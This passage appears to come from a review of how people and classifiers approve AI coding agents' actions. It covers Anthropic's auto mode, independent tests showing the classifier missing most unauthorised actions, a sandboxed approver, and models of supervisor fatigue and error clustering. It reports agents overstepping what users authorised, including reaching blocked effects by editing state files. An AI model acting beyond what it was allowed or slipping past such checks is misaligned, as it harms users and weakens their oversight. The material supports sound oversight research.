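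Users also chose their own mode. The product's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, and people seem to follow that advice. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to check each step by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If manual sessions involve more dangerous work, they could contain more serious harm even when the supervision is better, so the comparison adds little to the experiment, although the two are consistent.

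### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on running software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent should touch, how much damage it might do or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the outcome of each with a record of what the request allowed.

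| Test of auto mode | Cases | Unauthorised or dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions beyond what a user had authorised | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% overall; 70% of those that reached the classifier |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted, clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Part of the difference comes from the design of auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check. More than a third of the actions were edits of this kind. When the agent lacked the proper command for a job, it often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Auto mode was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions would mostly be shell commands, which was wrong for these tasks. The problem was worst on tasks that involved clearing out old files, where auto mode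 missed 93 per cent of the unauthorised actions.

The rest of the difference comes from the kinds of requests tested. Ji and colleagues describe their tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's and don't think the results conflict. A planted command that wipes a disk is dangerous whatever the user asked for, but whether an agent may delete a particular old server depends on what the user meant. Misjudging that kind of consent caused most of the misses in March.

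Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked about 30 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 32 per cent of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. When a request leaves it unclear whether an action is authorised, the sensible response is to ask the user.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. For example, it now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. These changes give the classifier facts it lacked in the original design. They may have improved the results on ambiguous requests, but the August experiment couldn't test this because its commands were clearly dangerous.

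### Judging what a command does

A later independent study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether more facts help. It begins with a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program by running a list of instructions stored in the project. In one project the list deletes only temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command looks the same in both, so neither a person nor a model can tell from reading it which files it will delete.

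Wu and colleagues built an approver that runs each command in a sandbox before ruling on it. Software records which files changed, which secrets the command read and whether it tried to reach the network. A model compares these effects with the user's request, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The agent receives nothing until the model decides.

The evaluation used 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could easily lead to harm. With no approval step, 19.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8 per cent under auto mode and 6.7 per cent under the new approver. The agent often avoided harm without any help, so these figures are not the approvers' miss rates. In the fairest comparison, which ran both approvers inside Claude Code with the same models, the rate was 14.8 per cent with auto mode and 10 per cent with the new approver.

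A second set of tasks hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Auto mode left harm in 63 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues also gave their own approver different amounts of information:

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins wrongly blocked |
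|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the recorded effects, the approver stopped a lot of harm only by treating every action as suspect. With them, it could tell harmful actions from harmless ones, which no change of threshold could have achieved. The extra check added little time, and a typical approval still took about three seconds.

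These results don't measure auto mode exactly as customers use it, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and the agent on a model from a third company. The sandbox can undo only what happens inside it, so the method wouldn't help with a sent email or a payment. Wu and colleagues left out Codex's comparable automatic reviewer. By default, it reviews only requests to act outside the project's workspace, so most of the harm in these tasks wouldn't have reached it.

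Human approval has the same weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Someone who read the command text carefully would do better than the August testers, but would still approve the cleanup command that deletes the source code.

### When people do as well as the model

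People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated agent through one day of emails, purchases and files. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, some left the decisions to a model, and some set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

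Yan's figures imply that people approving each action stopped about 60 per cent of the overreach, the model about 54 per cent, and participants' rules about 40 per cent. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved most of the overreach. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably reduce total time.

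The result differs greatly from the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because of the conditions in Yan's study. Overreach was common, making up more than a third of the actions, and participants had at most 18 requests to answer, all in plain language and about things they understood. The studies also used different people and different kinds of harm, so rarity and fatigue alone may not explain the gap. Still, the gap fits older research on monitoring, and it suggests that a person's approval is worth more when the system seldom asks for it and explains the consequences.

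### What users do with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions to describe how people used agents before auto mode. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop a bad one by refusing it. The experienced users had in effect moved from this management by consent to management by exception, in which they let the agent run and had to step in while it was working.

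Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually, but notes that some people may be changing the default settings to suit a preference they always had. Those who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since people who found the agent untrustworthy may have stopped using it. More interruptions don't prove better supervision either, because the study counted how often people stepped in but didn't measure how many serious mistakes they missed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of the agent's steps pass without intervening.

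Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In air traffic control terms, the agent was reporting an exception before anything had visibly failed. Such questions should be especially useful when requests are ambiguous, as in Ji and colleagues' test, because only the user knows what they meant.

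The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether they were the right ones. Asking questions also doesn't protect against the confident mistakes described earlier, because the agent doesn't ask when it has no doubts.

Complex work also seems to get less supervision. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's service for software developers, some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of the agents' actions on simple tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Complex tasks involve many more steps, so reviewing every step is impractical. By August, according to Vorwerck, agents were working nine times as long between interruptions as they had under the old default. One of the Nuro engineer's agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready for him to review.

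### Does supervising agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the problem goes deeper than too many requests, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users are trying to finish a piece of work while supervising an agent that produces more material than anyone can read, so they take shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

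Over months, users also do less of the work themselves and lose skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. People who learn a job with an agent may never develop that skill.

The paper's most original argument is that poor supervision could also make the agents worse. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate their models, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training treats that approval as a success, the next model will produce more summaries of that kind, which will make it even easier to approve work without reading it. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the work.

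This is an argument supported by research from other fields, and the paper describes the loop only as a potential one. Nobody has yet shown it operating in a deployed agent. The evidence for lost skill includes self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from approving database commands. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since people got worse within a single session. It can't show whether their skills had faded or whether they would have recovered after a night's sleep.

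Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi question the argument that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work goes on, whereas a search engine returns results for the person to judge. They also question the argument that better-trained AI will need no supervision. They say this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that the training itself may depend on approvals from tired people.

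The paper's remedies mostly require more from the supervisor at selected moments. A user might write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption an approval depends on. An employer could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and appoint reviewers who gain nothing from a quick approval. The employer could also watch for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike designs that make them think harder.

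Auto mode is based on the same diagnosis but takes nearly the opposite approach, removing requests where Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would make people engage with them. The two approaches can be combined, because a classifier that handles routine commands gives the user time to examine a plan properly or test finished work. The paper recommends automatic checks only for matters that need no judgement. The August experiment suggests that this limit is too strict for single commands, because a model judged them better than a person working through a long list. However, auto mode does nothing to prevent the loss of skill, and may speed it up by giving users even less contact with the work.

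### When should a person take back control?

Most permission systems judge one action at a time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's recent history matters too, because its errors tend to cluster. If an agent misreads a failed test and so edits the wrong file, the confusing result makes its next diagnosis worse.

They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model that statisticians also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a simple version,

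rate of new errors = background rate + a contribution from each past error,

and each contribution shrinks with time. Suppose the background rate is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.5, which halves every 30 minutes. After an error at 14:00, the rate is 0.6. If another follows at 14:30, the first still contributes 0.25, so the rate rises to 0.85. With no further errors, it falls to about 0.29 by 15:30.

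A supervisor might take over when the rate rises above 0.7 and hand the work back when it drops below 0.3. Using two limits avoids constant switching, as it does for a chattering alarm. In the full model, the supervisor also decides how thoroughly to check the work, and software learns when to switch by weighing the quality of the project against errors, human time and handovers.

Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster, using records of 163 coding-agent sessions and 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing goals. In both sets, a model that used past errors predicted later ones better than a similar model that ignored them. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors are provisional. The 78 coding sessions used for testing contained only 52 errors. Better prediction doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch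 of work could produce several independently.

The switching policy was tested only in a simulation, where it did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. The amount of human control depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions, such as how strongly errors tend to trigger other errors. When the agent started in charge, the person had control for 0.9 per cent of the time if this tendency was half its usual strength, 46 per cent at the usual strength, and 74 per cent at one and a half times the usual strength. A company that misjudged this tendency could badly overstaff or understaff its supervision.

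Yan and colleagues assume that human checking makes errors less likely to spread and that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. Their model penalizes every handover but leaves out the time a person needs to catch up. They accept that delayed detection would change the best policy and might call for more continuous supervision.

Even so, the model suggests an improvement to auto mode's rule for returning to the human. Three blocks in a row is a reasonable sign of a cluster, but 20 blocks in a session count the same whether they occur over ten minutes or ten hours. Giving recent blocks more weight would distinguish an agent in trouble from one that has been running for a long time. Like a cumulative sum, such a rule can't help with the first serious mistake of a quiet session.
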